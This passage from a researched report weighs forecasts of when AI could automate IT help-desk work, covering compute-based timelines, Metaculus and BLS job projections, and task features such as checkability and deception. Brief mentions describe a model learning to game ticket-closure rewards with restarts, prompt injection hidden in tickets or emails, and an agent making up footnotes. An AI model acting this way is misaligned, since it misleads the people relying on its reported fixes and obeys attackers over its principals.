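The comparison gives a date only if AI needs about as much computing power as the people it replaces. Erdil thinks it will need at least that much at first. Computers do arithmetic billions of times faster than people, but they translate only about 1,000 times faster. Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports, was less than 10 times faster than people. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that evolution has made people good at. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, that tasks that are hard for people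 are often easy for machines and vice versa. AI models also need more data than people to learn the same thing.

Some forecasters object that AI already produces text far faster than anyone can think. On the forum LessWrong, Erdil replied that a model can produce random words extremely fast but needs more time per word as the required quality rises. He therefore prefers to compare total computing power.

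Erdil's evidence from the market is weaker. In early 2025 the AI industry had the equivalent of a few million H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip, and earned about $10,000 a year from each. That is close to world output per person, and revenue per chip had not grown since ChatGPT appeared, even though the models had become much better. Erdil concluded that AI systems were not many times more productive than a typical worker. But AI companies use many chips for training and research, which earn nothing directly, and competition can push the price of a task far below what a person would charge. A chip could therefore do several people's work and still bring in only $10,000 a year.

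The assumption could also be too generous to AI. Erdil told Barnett that developers had already trained models with as much computation as a human brain uses in learning, about 10²⁴ operations by his estimate. Those models still couldn't do most jobs, so their software was less efficient than the brain's.

The date depends far more on how fast AI computing capacity grows than on how much computing power AI needs. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months, a figure cited in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. If AI needs ten times more or less computing power than Erdil assumes, the date moves by 3.3 doublings, or about two years at this pace. Starting from NVIDIA's 2024 total and growing at the same pace, AI chips would match all human brains in about 2031 and reach 10²⁶ operations per second in about 2033, not 2045.

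Spending on chips would have to keep growing very fast to stay on that path. NVIDIA's annualised revenue is already about a twentieth of the $10 trillion that Erdil called generous, which leaves room for only four or five more doublings. Even with enough computing power, people might not have worked out how to use it.

### Besiroglu's count of missing abilities

Besiroglu reaches a late date for full automation by counting the abilities AI still lacks. Between about 2015 and 2025, AI learned to play complex games, then to use language, then to reason through mathematics and code. He counts roughly one major ability every three years. Over the same period, developers increased the computing power used for training by nine or ten factors of ten, so each ability took about a thousandfold increase.

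He listed three abilities that might still be missing: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and other media as fully as people do. If AI gained one every three years, it would have all three by about 2034. But if each requires another three factors of ten in computing, the three together require nine, and Besiroglu expected only three or four more before computing took up a sizeable share of the world's output. In that case, AI would gain one more major ability by about 2030 and the others much later.

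The weakness of this method is that nobody knows how many abilities remain. Erdil thinks there are more than people suppose, because each time AI masters one, others turn out to be holding it back. He says someone could also have thought a decade or two ago that only one or two were left. Barnett was more impressed by how quickly AI solved each new test that critics proposed. Since then, the time horizon of AI agents on coding tasks has grown rapidly, which suggests that coherence over long tasks was a smaller obstacle than Besiroglu feared, at least in programming.

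### How Erdil's forecasts have moved

Each time Erdil has given a new date, it has been earlier than the last.

| Date of forecast | Event | Erdil's median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI can do 99% of current fully remote jobs | 2063 |
| Early 2025 | AI can do any job that people could do remotely | about 2055 |
| April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | about 2045 |
| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

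The wording of Erdil's forecast has changed. His 2040 date comes from Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo. If "full automation" there includes physical work, his date for remote work alone would be even earlier.

Erdil has acknowledged two errors in the 2023 forecast. He had expected AI to take about twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. He had also expected the leading AI companies to need about 10 years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue, but by early 2025 they looked likely to do so by 2028 or 2029. He considered the revenue error more important because few people earn a living from mathematics. According to a later review posted under the 2023 dialogue that Habryka moderated, AI had progressed substantially faster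 than in Erdil's median scenario.

His forecast fell from 30 years to 20 within a few months in 2025, and by then he had changed his method. With Barnett, he said he saw no clear trend in AI's ability to carry out plans and use common sense, so he relied on a very broad estimate of how hard the problem might be, based on how much computation evolution could have used to produce human intelligence. This estimate leaves a large chance of a very long wait. The April essay instead extrapolated from revenue, which gives an earlier date.

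Barnett asked why Erdil did not move his forecast even earlier, since someone whose forecasts always shift in the same direction should expect the next one to shift that way too. Erdil answered that he had not revised his forecasts often enough to show a bias, and that he thought Kokotajlo's dates were wrong. He has since moved his date earlier twice more. This doesn't prove that his 2040 median is too late, but his three previous medians each lasted less than two years.

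Erdil's remaining disagreement with Kokotajlo is mostly about automating AI research. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that better AI will set off a runaway improvement in AI software within three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not. In 2025, Erdil had given about a 10% chance of a similar event over a decade.

In 2025 Erdil told Barnett that AI learning to play unfamiliar Pokémon games would change his mind more than revenue growth would. Besiroglu said much the same about any new game from Steam, an online games shop. Erdil now expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median is still 2040, so he must expect other obstacles to remain after AI passes the games test.

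### What this view allows for IT support

Help desks could become automatable well before 2040. In early 2025, Erdil gave human-level AI about a 15% chance of arriving by the end of the decade. He considered the next five years the most likely five-year period for its arrival because computing power was growing so fast.

Erdil and Barnett expect AI's main economic effect to come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy, more than from doing brilliant research. Erdil also doubts that AI will automate AI research much sooner than other remote work, because researchers have to deal with messy situations too. If he is right, IT support could be automated before AI research, though this is an inference because neither man discusses help desks.

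Even on Erdil's assumptions, computing power would not limit the automation of IT support. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per worker, replacing the 750,600 user support specialists in the US would take about 7.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, just under a fifth of the capacity of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024. Their total pay is about $50 billion a year, a quarter of one percent of the $20 trillion threshold. AI companies could therefore automate all of this work at almost any stage of their revenue growth, as long as the AI was good enough.

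Erdil's list of missing abilities is a better guide to the order in which support work might be automated. Barnett argued that most jobs need a long memory of earlier events and local details, such as a technician's knowledge of which office has the unreliable printer. Erdil agreed that solving this problem alone could be worth trillions of dollars a year. He regards common sense as a separate problem, because models also made odd mistakes on short tasks. When the models of early 2025 got lost in a game, they often concluded that the game was broken instead of reconsidering where they were.

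Another of his examples resembles troubleshooting. A model had to find a password in one of 16 numbered files and paid a dollar for each file it opened. Under the rules, if a file was empty, every file with a lower number was empty too, so only the last file could hold the password. The models opened files at random. A technician helping the employee who can't connect from a hotel faces the same kind of choice, because a good first check rules out most of the possible causes. These examples come from models that are nearly two years old, and Erdil's prediction about Steam games implies that he expects this weakness to shrink quickly.

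On this view, password resets and other tier 1 requests should become automatable first, since they need little memory and few decisions. Much tier 2 work would follow when AI can keep track of a company's systems and revise its diagnosis when a fix fails. Automation of the whole remote job, including handling a company-wide outage with an unfamiliar cause, might come near the end of the sequence.

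As a rough guide to timing, NVIDIA's revenue would equal a tenth of the world's remote wages by about 2029 and half by about 2035 on the slower path that reaches $20 trillion in 2040. If AI took over work in proportion to that revenue, a help desk with mostly routine tickets could lose much of its remote work by the early 2030s, even if Erdil is right that full automation will come around 2040.

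## The view that change comes slowly, occupation by occupation

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about when AI will be able to do remote work. Many economists think the longer wait will come after AI has that ability, while employers work out how to use it. These economists expect AI to take over help-desk work the way earlier machines took over the work of telephone operators and typing pools, over many years and at a different speed in each occupation.

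*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) calls people who hold this view "the patient". They expect AI to displace some workers and help others over several decades or longer. Tawil's examples include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The group doubts both the technology and how quickly employers will adopt it. In its view, today's AI makes unpredictable errors, learns too little from its situation and fails on unusual cases, so it will need more than ten years to do many work tasks reliably. The argument about employers applies even to an AI that does the job well.

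### Why a capable AI might spread slowly

The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that technology has tended to change occupations gradually, because a job combines many tasks and because employers and workers need time to fit a new tool into their work.

At a help desk, ordinary business arrangements and habits would delay automation. The company has to decide which accounts an AI may change without asking anyone, and its security staff have to agree. It will also want to settle in advance who bears the cost if the AI resets a password for a thief posing as an employee. A company that buys support from a contractor may have to wait for the contract to run out. Some employees will keep ringing a technician they know. A better AI would shorten some of these delays but not remove them.

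The *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on the forecasting website Metaculus collects users' predictions about US jobs and publishes some of their reasoning. One forecaster relies on the O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If one bad step ruins the whole result, a job needs a person for as long as any single step does, even when machines do the other steps perfectly. For example, an AI might trace an employee's VPN problem to the company's firewall, but the employee still can't work until someone with the authority to change the firewall does so.

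The same forecaster expects demand for the work to rise as it gets cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who saw that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. The effect has to be large to protect jobs. If AI cuts the time technicians spend on each ticket by 40%, the number of tickets has to rise by two-thirds for the help desk to need as many hours as it did before.

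IT support may not get an increase that big. Employees ask for help when something goes wrong, and cheaper help doesn't make more laptops fail. However, a company could start helping with home networks or personal phones, which many help desks now refuse to support, and small firms with no help desk might buy one. Tawil describes what happens when demand is roughly fixed. If a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout machines and one attendant, each remaining worker handles more sales, but the shop employs fewer people. IT support looks closer to the shop than to the steam engine, though this is an inference.

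The forecaster who makes these arguments thinks they hold for 2030. By 2035, however, the forecaster expects AI to have improved so much that it outweighs them, and unemployment to be far above its usual level of about 4%.

Metaculus quotes Patrick Molgaard, one of five Pro Forecasters it employs on the project, who gives the example of photographic process workers. They developed film and ran the machines that printed it. Digital cameras had made nearly all of this work unnecessary, yet the number of workers took five years, from 2010 to 2015, to fall by half. Digital cameras were already common before 2010, so the whole change took longer.

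The parallel is imperfect, since people stopped wanting film developed, whereas employees will still want help with their computers, whether a person or an AI provides it. Halving in five years is also a fall of about 13% a year, which is slow only compared with the pace of the technology. If US user support shrank at that rate, it would lose about 375,000 of its 750,600 jobs in five years, whereas the Bureau projects a loss of about 26,000 in ten.

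### What Metaculus forecasters expect by 2035

Metaculus opened the hub in April 2026, together with a tournament of 93 questions about US work. Anyone can register and forecast. The five Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their past accuracy, also have to explain their reasoning. Each person assigns probabilities across the full range of possible outcomes, and Metaculus combines the forecasts by taking a median that gives recent ones more weight.

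Forecasters in the tournament stake no money and compete for $35,000 in prizes. Metaculus will not award the $20,000 for long-term questions until 2036, so forecasters have little financial reason to update those answers. Metaculus has a good record on shorter questions but concedes that these run longer than its usual ones.

Metaculus' *Forecast Statistics Dashboard* (2026) showed a median forecast on 5 December 2026 that US employment would fall 2.2% between 2025 and 2035. The first-round median was a fall of about 3%. The table gives the overall figure and the occupations with the lowest and highest forecasts. Its last column gives the range containing the middle half of the combined forecast's probability.

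| US employment compared with 2025 | Median for 2030 | Median for 2035 | Middle half of the forecast for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |
| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| Financial specialists | −3.3% | −9.7% | −26.8% to +3.6% |
| Services sales representatives | −2.3% | −8.8% | −27.2% to +3.1% |
| Physicians | +2.1% | +4.0% | −5.1% to +13.3% |
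| Engineers | +3.7% | +4.9% | −8.0% to +22.8% |
| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% |

In the first round, Metaculus reported that the most exposed occupations would shrink by 17.2% by 2035 and the least exposed would grow by 4.6%. "Exposed" is misleading because Metaculus forms the groups from the forecasts themselves. It averages the three lowest occupation forecasts and the three highest, so the two groups are bound to differ. The same calculation with December's figures gives a fall of 9.6% and a rise of 6.9%.

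The three occupations at the bottom are the same as in the first round, but forecasters now expect a little over half the loss they did in the spring. That is surprising because the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier over the same months. Some of the change may come from different people taking part, since only 45 to 61 people answered each question.

The hub has no question about computer support. The nearest occupations it covers are software developers, who also work with computers, and services sales representatives, who also deal with customers all day, often remotely. If support followed them, it would lose roughly a tenth of its jobs by 2035. This is a loose inference, because support includes physical work that the other two lack, which should protect jobs, but also more routine requests, which should put jobs at risk.

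Metaculus also asked how employment would change if AI stopped improving at about its 2026 level. The median forecast was a rise of 0.7% by 2035, about 3 percentage points above the main forecast. Applied to the Bureau's count of 170.3 million jobs, the difference implies that forecasters expect further progress in AI to reduce employment by about 5 million jobs. The comparison is rough because fewer people answered the question about stagnation.

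Forecasters also disagree substantially, which the median doesn't show. Ľuboš Saloky, another Pro Forecaster, expects employment to be about 11% lower in 2035, counting people who give up looking for work.

### The official outlook for support workers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that jobs for computer support specialists would grow 5% from 2022 to 2032, a figure that still appears in CareerFitter's *Computer Support Specialist*, and 6% from 2023 to 2033, according to the careers site Vault. A year later it projected a 3% fall, and its latest figures for user and network support add up to a fall of just under 3%.

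In its 2024–34 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected chatbots to reduce employment in user support but also to free some specialists for more complex cases. It expected slow growth in network support for reasons that have little to do with AI. Small organisations may find it cheaper to hire an outside firm, and employers increasingly prefer network architects, who can design a network as well as maintain it.

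The Bureau expects much steeper losses in occupations that machines have been taking over for longer. It projects that employment will fall by 34% by 2035 for word processors and typists, nearly 28% for telephone operators and 26% for data entry keyers, according to the technology news site TechInformed. Customer service representatives do work closer to that of help-desk staff, and the Bureau projects that their employment will fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs, because it expects computers that process speech and language to handle more of their calls.

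Official figures also allow a rough estimate of how fast employers could cut support staff without dismissing anyone. The 2024–34 projection included about 50,500 openings a year for computer support specialists, all to replace people who change occupation or stop working. That is 5.7% of the 882,300 jobs in 2024. If employers filled none of these openings and people kept leaving at the same rate, employment would halve in about 12 years. A fall as fast as the one among photographic process workers would require layoffs or closures.

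### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation whose work is mainly non-physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). These forecasts are about AI's ability, while those from Metaculus and the Bureau are about how many people will have jobs.

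The wording makes the date late for IT support because, as in the other broad forecasts, the hardest occupation sets the date and the standard is higher than a help desk needs. But the wording also includes the assumption that automation happens this century, which excludes the possibility that it takes longer or never happens. The medians would be later without that assumption.

The panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic, and before Patel and Erdil moved their dates earlier in November.

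The panel could still be right, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the panel was asked about every kind of desk job, including those where good work is hard to tell from bad. But the panel's medians do not reflect the strongest evidence of faster progress. Even if the panel is right, AI could run the remote part of a help desk many years before it beats the best surveyors, editors and tax lawyers.

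### Why a job forecast does not date an ability

The Bureau assumes that technology progresses steadily and that nearly everyone who wants a job in the projection's final year has one. If AI made every industry twice as productive, projected output would double and projected employment would stay the same. The Bureau could allow for AI raising productivity more in some industries than in others, but it has no data to base this on and chooses not to guess.

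Employment can also stay high after AI becomes able to do a job. If an AI that could run a help desk alone appeared in late 2034, most employers would not have finished testing it by 2035, and the number of technicians might still match the Bureau's projection. Employment can also fall before AI can do the whole job. If a tool cuts the average ticket time by a third and a company's staff ask for no more help than before, the company needs a third fewer hours of work on tickets. Moving a help desk to a cheaper country reduces US employment without any AI.

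Metaculus forecasts have the same limit, although the forecasters do take AI into account. Their median forecast is that US labour productivity, the output from an hour of work, will rise by 27.5% between 2025 and 2035. Suppose, as a rough test, that AI did all the work of the 37% of jobs that Dingel and Neiman think people could do from home, and all jobs are equally productive. Productivity would rise by 37% if the displaced workers found similar work elsewhere and by 59% if they stopped working, before counting any other improvement.

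The median forecaster therefore doesn't expect AI to be doing all remote work by 2035. But that forecast doesn't show whether forecasters think AI won't be able to do the work or employers won't yet have let it. Forecasts of AI use suggest that slow adoption by employers is at least part of the reason. About 15% of US workers used AI daily in May 2026, and the median forecasts are 52% for 2030 and 67% for 2035, which would still leave a third of workers not using it every day.

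### The case for faster adoption

People who expect rapid change have a good answer to the historical argument. Employers were slow to adopt electricity and computers because they had to rebuild factories and offices around them. An AI that could flexibly substitute for a worker would need only what a new employee needs, and companies regularly take on new employees. If AI reaches that level, employers may avoid the rebuilding that was the slowest part of past transitions. AI could also do much of the remaining setup, since connecting a ticket system to a company's other software is remote work.

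Companies would also have strong incentives to automate. Tawil notes that AI works around the clock and requires no health insurance or payroll taxes, and that companies built around AI could force older rivals to follow. This applies to IT support more than to most work, because contractors already do so much of it. Firms in computer systems design and related services, many of which sell support to other businesses, employed 21% of US user support specialists in 2024. A company could move to AI without reorganising its own help desk, by choosing a cheaper contractor that uses AI when the old contract ended.

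Licensing would not slow the automation of IT support much. Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Forecasting AI's Impact on the Economy with Deger Turan, CEO of Metaculus*, discuss how regulation and licensing will increasingly affect which jobs change. The law decides who may practise medicine, but for support technicians the Bureau mentions only certificates that some employers ask for.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that history is a poor guide for another reason. Earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular industries and left people clear roles, such as running the new machines. AI has improved within a few years and affects junior staff in many fields at once, so a technician who loses a job may find that other office jobs are disappearing too. He thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Anthropic sells such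 AI, and researchers disagree about whether payroll data show job losses from AI.

This reply is strongest if AI arrives as a complete substitute for a worker. If it arrives as a series of better tools, each handling a few more kinds of ticket, every tool needs its own approvals and plans for handling failures, and the view that change comes slowly fits well. Even with a complete substitute, somebody would need to answer for its mistakes, and an AI with access to every account in a company is a greater security risk than one new technician.

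Molgaard's position falls between the two. He expects AI to change the economy faster than almost any earlier technology, but thinks companies built around AI will need several years to displace the old ones. He also thinks that even jobs that look easy to automate contain many small tasks that AI will take time to learn. For IT support, this suggests a delay of perhaps five to ten years between the first AI that could do the remote job and most help desks using one. That range is an inference from his film example and from how quickly support staff leave the occupation, and the delay would be shorter if contractors competed hard on price.

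## Which task features decide what is automated first

Employers can hand over only the work that AI can do, and AI has learned some kinds of work years before others. Researchers explain this order by the features of the tasks. Some features affect how easily developers can train a model to do a task, and others affect how much an employer risks by letting the model do it alone. These features vary even within a single help desk job, where a technician may reset passwords, open up laptops and deal with suspicious callers.

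### Checkable results, training data and task length

AI developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. This works best when the program can tell success from failure quickly and reliably. A program can run code to see whether it works, but it can't easily tell whether an essay is good. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect slower progress in writing than in coding. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, saw a similar pattern when they asked 52 AI experts how much human involvement 844 computer tasks needed. Occupations with more routine tasks and easily verified results tended to need less.

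At a help desk, the user can usually confirm that a fix worked. A closed ticket is weaker evidence of a fix, because restarting a computer often clears the symptom without fixing the fault. If developers rewarded a model for closing tickets, it could learn to recommend restarts without ever looking for the cause.

Models also need examples to learn from. Software engineers have published enormous amounts of code, which is one reason Erdil expected AI to take over coding early. For IT support, public manuals and forums cover most faults in widely used products, but not the problems recorded only in companies' own ticket systems. A model may therefore be able to diagnose why a laptop loses its printer connection, but not why one hospital's booking system freezes on Mondays.

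Long tasks are harder because errors accumulate. If an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices a mistake, it completes a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Agents that catch their own errors do much better, which is partly why agents can now complete longer tasks. Calendar time matters less than the number of steps that depend on each other. A software rollout may take three weeks, but a technician can split it into short steps and check each one. Diagnosing an outage is harder to split up, because what to try next depends on what the last test showed.

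### Unwritten knowledge and awkward software

Workers know many things they have never put into words, which economists call tacit knowledge. A technician may know that a warehouse's scanners stop working whenever somebody updates the label printer. An AI can't learn this from records if nobody wrote it down. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, found that better-paid occupations rely on more tacit knowledge, and suggested that this protects senior staff better than junior staff. At a help desk, that would put tier 1 work, which largely follows written procedures, at risk before an experienced technician's work.

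This obstacle may shrink faster than the others. An AI agent that read every ticket for a year could find the link between the scanners and the printer by itself, and its notes would stay with the company when staff left.

Awkward software is another obstacle. In computer use, an AI agent operates ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. In February 2026 an Epoch AI staff member asked two agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack and to Epoch AI's own website, a tedious job that usually took about two hours. Claude's browser extension couldn't copy the whole text at once and began copying it block by block. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas moved the main text but made up the footnotes. The staff member gave AI an even chance of managing the whole job by mid-2028. They gave an earlier date for rebuilding an interactive economic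 model, although that takes a person several days.

In 2025 Barnett had described the same weakness in Operator, an OpenAI agent that kept returning to the same page because it couldn't work out how to move on. Erdil and Barnett discussed how a chatbot shown that page could probably have told him which button to press. The model had the knowledge but didn't apply it while acting. Epoch AI reported that time horizons for on-screen work were far shorter than for coding but were growing about as fast, so these failures may not last.

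AI agents can avoid some of this difficulty in IT support. Administrators already manage many accounts, licences and installations by typing commands or running scripts, which an agent can do without looking at a screen. It would still need computer use to operate an old accounting program that has no such commands, or to see what an employee sees during a remote session.

### The cost of mistakes

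Reversibility matters because it determines how closely people must supervise an AI agent. If a technician can undo a mistake in a minute, an employer can let the agent try things and correct its failures. Otherwise, someone has to approve the step first, and the employer saves less. For example, while ChatGPT Atlas was working on an article, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent a draft with garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. The draft was not sent.

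Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, turned this idea into a formula. They had four AI models rate 2,087 work activities on how well AI could do them, from 0 to 3, and on how much harm a failure could cause, from 1 (a minor inefficiency) to 5 (injury or death). An activity that AI does very well at little risk scores 1. A risk rating of 4 (severe legal trouble) caps the score at 0.3 however capable the AI is, and a rating of 5 sets it to zero. Following the O-ring theory, they give each task the score of its lowest-scoring activity.

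Under this method, one risky step can lower the score of a whole task. Suppose AI can fully handle all three steps of a password reset, which are confirming the caller's identity, changing the password and recording the ticket. The last two carry little risk and score 1. But if letting in an impostor could lead to a lawsuit, the identity check scores 0.3, and so does the whole reset, although a simple average would be 0.77. The example is illustrative, and Gao and Huang chose the caps themselves rather than estimating them from what companies do. The AI models that did the rating also date from 2024. Still, managers do seem to be cautious, which supports the broader point that risk can hold back automation. On the activities where the models disagreed most about the risk, the managers and legal experts on the panel rated it 0.35 points higher than the models did.

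### Callers who lie

Thieves who pose as employees are another obstacle to automation. They typically call to say they have lost a phone and need a new password. The cleaning-products company Clorox alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that its help-desk contractor, Cognizant, had given passwords to a hacker who asked for them. Cognizant disputed responsibility. The case shows that people also fail to stop impostors, and that the cost can reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

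Deception differs from the other obstacles because attackers adapt. An attacker whose story fails can call again with a better one. If thousands of companies used the same AI model, an attacker who found a story that worked could repeat it at all of them. Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a ticket or email in the hope that the AI agent will obey them. Training against such attacks is hard because a successful deception looks like an ordinary resolved ticket, sometimes for weeks.

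An AI agent handling reset requests has some advantages over a person, since it doesn't get tired and an angry executive can't embarrass it into skipping a check. A company can also allow a reset only when the employee approves it on a registered device, so that the decision doesn't depend on the conversation. But an employee who has really lost that device tells the same story as a thief posing as that employee. Judging from how these attacks work, employers are likely to keep a person, or require an office visit, for this case long after AI handles ordinary resets.

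### How much money is at stake for developers

AI companies have more reason to work on skills that are well paid. Epoch AI compares about 1.7 million US software engineers, who earn a median of $133,000, with about 350,000 people in writing jobs, who earn a median of around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay gives roughly $226 billion a year for software and $25 billion for writing. The same calculation for US user support specialists gives about $46 billion, nearly twice as much as writing and a fifth as much as software.

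The incentive argument explains why coding came first better than it explains how far behind IT support will be. Taken alone, it implies that developers would work on support well after software, but their agents can improve at support without being trained specifically for it. An agent that can debug a program has learned much of what it needs to read a log file, and agents that answer customers' calls learn to explain a fix to an annoyed person. Developers also have a good reason to build support products, since every large company buys IT support.

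### Moravec's paradox

Physical work raises the question of why machines fail at things that people find easy. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily pick out every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but matched people at outlining objects in pictures only in the 2010s. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that formal reasoning is easy to build into machines while perception and movement are hard, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has had much longer to improve seeing and moving than algebra, so the older skills are harder to copy.

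Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argued that a skill isn't necessarily hard to automate just because it evolved long ago. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore added a second condition, that being better at the skill must have helped an animal survive and reproduce. Sharp eyes help an animal regardless of what others can do, but communicating well helps little when the rest of the species communicates badly.

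The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution can't have encoded our knowledge in our genes. Erdil thinks evolution shaped the brain's structure and its way of learning, and each person learns the rest in one lifetime. Leading AI models already train with as much computation as a brain uses in learning, and with far more data, so the brain must have a better method wherever they still do worse. Erdil expects the brain's methods to be best for the skills under the strongest evolutionary pressure.

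Erdil concluded that the wider the gap between typical and outstanding people with the same amount of training, the sooner AI should master the skill. When a trait matters a great deal for survival, selection tends to remove the poor versions, and people end up similar. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. A wide gap therefore suggests that selection has acted less strongly on the skill. People tend to expect AI to master such skills later, because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers stand above everybody else.

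Chess is the clearest example. A middling club player is rated about 1,200 and a world champion about 2,800. Erdil estimates that chess programs needed about a 100,000-fold improvement in computing power and software to climb from one level to the other. Human brains differ far less than that in size or energy use. The likeliest explanation is that evolution never selected for chess, so people's ability at it varies widely by accident. Barnett's contrasting example was assembling flat-pack furniture, which almost anyone can do but which is still very hard for a robot.

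Erdil concedes that there are counterexamples. One reader of his essay pointed to Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, who far exceed most people in physical skill. Another replied that the gap is small in the movements evolution shaped. Walking a marathon takes about nine hours, 4.5 times as long as the fastest runner needs, but 4.5 times as much thinking time wouldn't help a beginner beat a chess champion. Image recognition is a more serious problem for the theory. Sight is ancient and valuable, yet AI matched people at outlining objects years before it could prove difficult theorems, because developers had millions of labelled pictures to train on. Management is an exception in the other direction. Executives differ greatly in ability, but there is little data on their decisions, and Erdil expected AI to make managers more productive without replacing them.

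The essay's predictions have held up well so far in mathematics and software, two of the areas Erdil expected to be automated early. Schaal tried to test the theory across the whole economy by having AI models score about 19,000 tasks on four features, including how much people's performance varies and how much training data exists. Management, science and engineering ranked as most automatable, and construction, farming and maintenance as least. That matches Erdil's predictions but is weak support for the theory, because the models scored the tasks by the theory's own criteria.

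In IT support, the theory suggests that diagnosing a network fault will be automatable before fetching a cable from behind a desk. Technicians differ a great deal in how well they find unusual faults, but much less in how well they plug in a monitor or notice that a caller sounds nervous. Erdil also distinguishes jobs done in person from jobs that need skilled hands. Handing over a new laptop requires only a person or a locker on site, while replacing a cracked screen requires manual skill and sight.

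### Six support tasks compared

The table applies eight of these features to six tasks. "Easier" means the feature makes the task easier to automate. The ratings are judgements based on the mechanisms above, not measurements. The table leaves out pay because pay concerns the job as a whole. The last column covers deciding whether to give access to a caller who may be an impostor.

| Feature | Password reset | VPN fault | Software rollout | Laptop repair | Major outage | Suspicious caller |
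|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the result | Easier | Easier | Mixed | Easier | Mixed | Harder |
| Training data | Easier | Easier | Easier | Mixed | Harder | Harder |
| Task length | Easier | Easier | Mixed | Easier | Harder | Easier |
| Unwritten local knowledge | Easier | Mixed | Harder | Easier | Harder | Mixed |
| Awkward software | Easier | Mixed | Mixed | Easier | Mixed | Easier |
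| Cost of mistakes | Mixed | Easier | Mixed | Mixed | Harder | Harder |
| Deception | Mixed | Easier | Easier | Easier | Mixed | Harder |
| Physical presence | Easier | Easier | Easier | Harder | Mixed | Easier |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading because they don't all matter equally. Laptop repair has only one "Harder", but it means the job needs a person or a capable robot. A software rollout has more, but technicians can reduce most of the risks by trying the new version on twenty machines first and reversing the update if an old program stops working. Password resets and VPN faults should therefore become automatable first, then rollouts. In an outage, AI could find the cause well before a company would let it decide alone what to switch off.

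Once AI does one part of a job, the remaining parts matter more. In Epoch AI's example, if AI writes better questions than a podcast's hosts can, the hosts' work shifts to asking good follow-up questions during the recording. If a help desk automates password resets, its technicians will spend more time on outages, unusual calls, and tickets the AI got wrong. Epoch AI's author thinks such shifts can continue for surprisingly long, because people often discover the next obstacle only when they reach it.

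### How researchers build exposure scores

Exposure studies try to rank whole occupations instead of single tasks. Most begin with the task lists in O*NET, which cover nearly 19,000 tasks in about 900 occupations. Most later studies follow the approach of Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who asked in 2023 whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks.

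Half credit for tasks that AI can do only with extra software matters more for IT support than for most jobs, because a chatbot with no access to a company's systems can explain a password reset but can't perform one. Suppose a technician divides the day equally among five tasks: answering questions (1), resetting accounts, diagnosing faults and installing software (0.5 each), and setting up equipment (0). The exposure score is 0.5. For the same AI and the same job, the score would be 0.2 if tasks that need extra software got no credit and 0.8 if they got full credit.

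Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) show in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that this choice also changes national estimates. They had seven newer AI models rescore the tasks and counted the workers in occupations scoring above 0.5.

| Credit for tasks that need extra software | Exposed workers, 2023 scores | Exposed workers, 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
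| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot settle how much credit to give, because the answer depends on how much one wants to count software that nobody has built yet. For help desks, the question is partly out of date because vendors already sell agents that connect to account systems.

Researchers also have to decide how to weight the tasks. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated how long workers spend on each task, using survey data on how often they do it and an AI model's ranking of which tasks take longer. By the usual method, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, but these take only 16% of the working time. Weighting by time changed 11 of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed. Customer service representatives and bookkeeping clerks dropped off the list because their exposed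 tasks are mostly quick transactions, while programmers and creative writers joined it. Support technicians' password resets are also quick transactions, so a score that counts tasks probably overstates how much of their time is exposed.

### What the scores show for IT support

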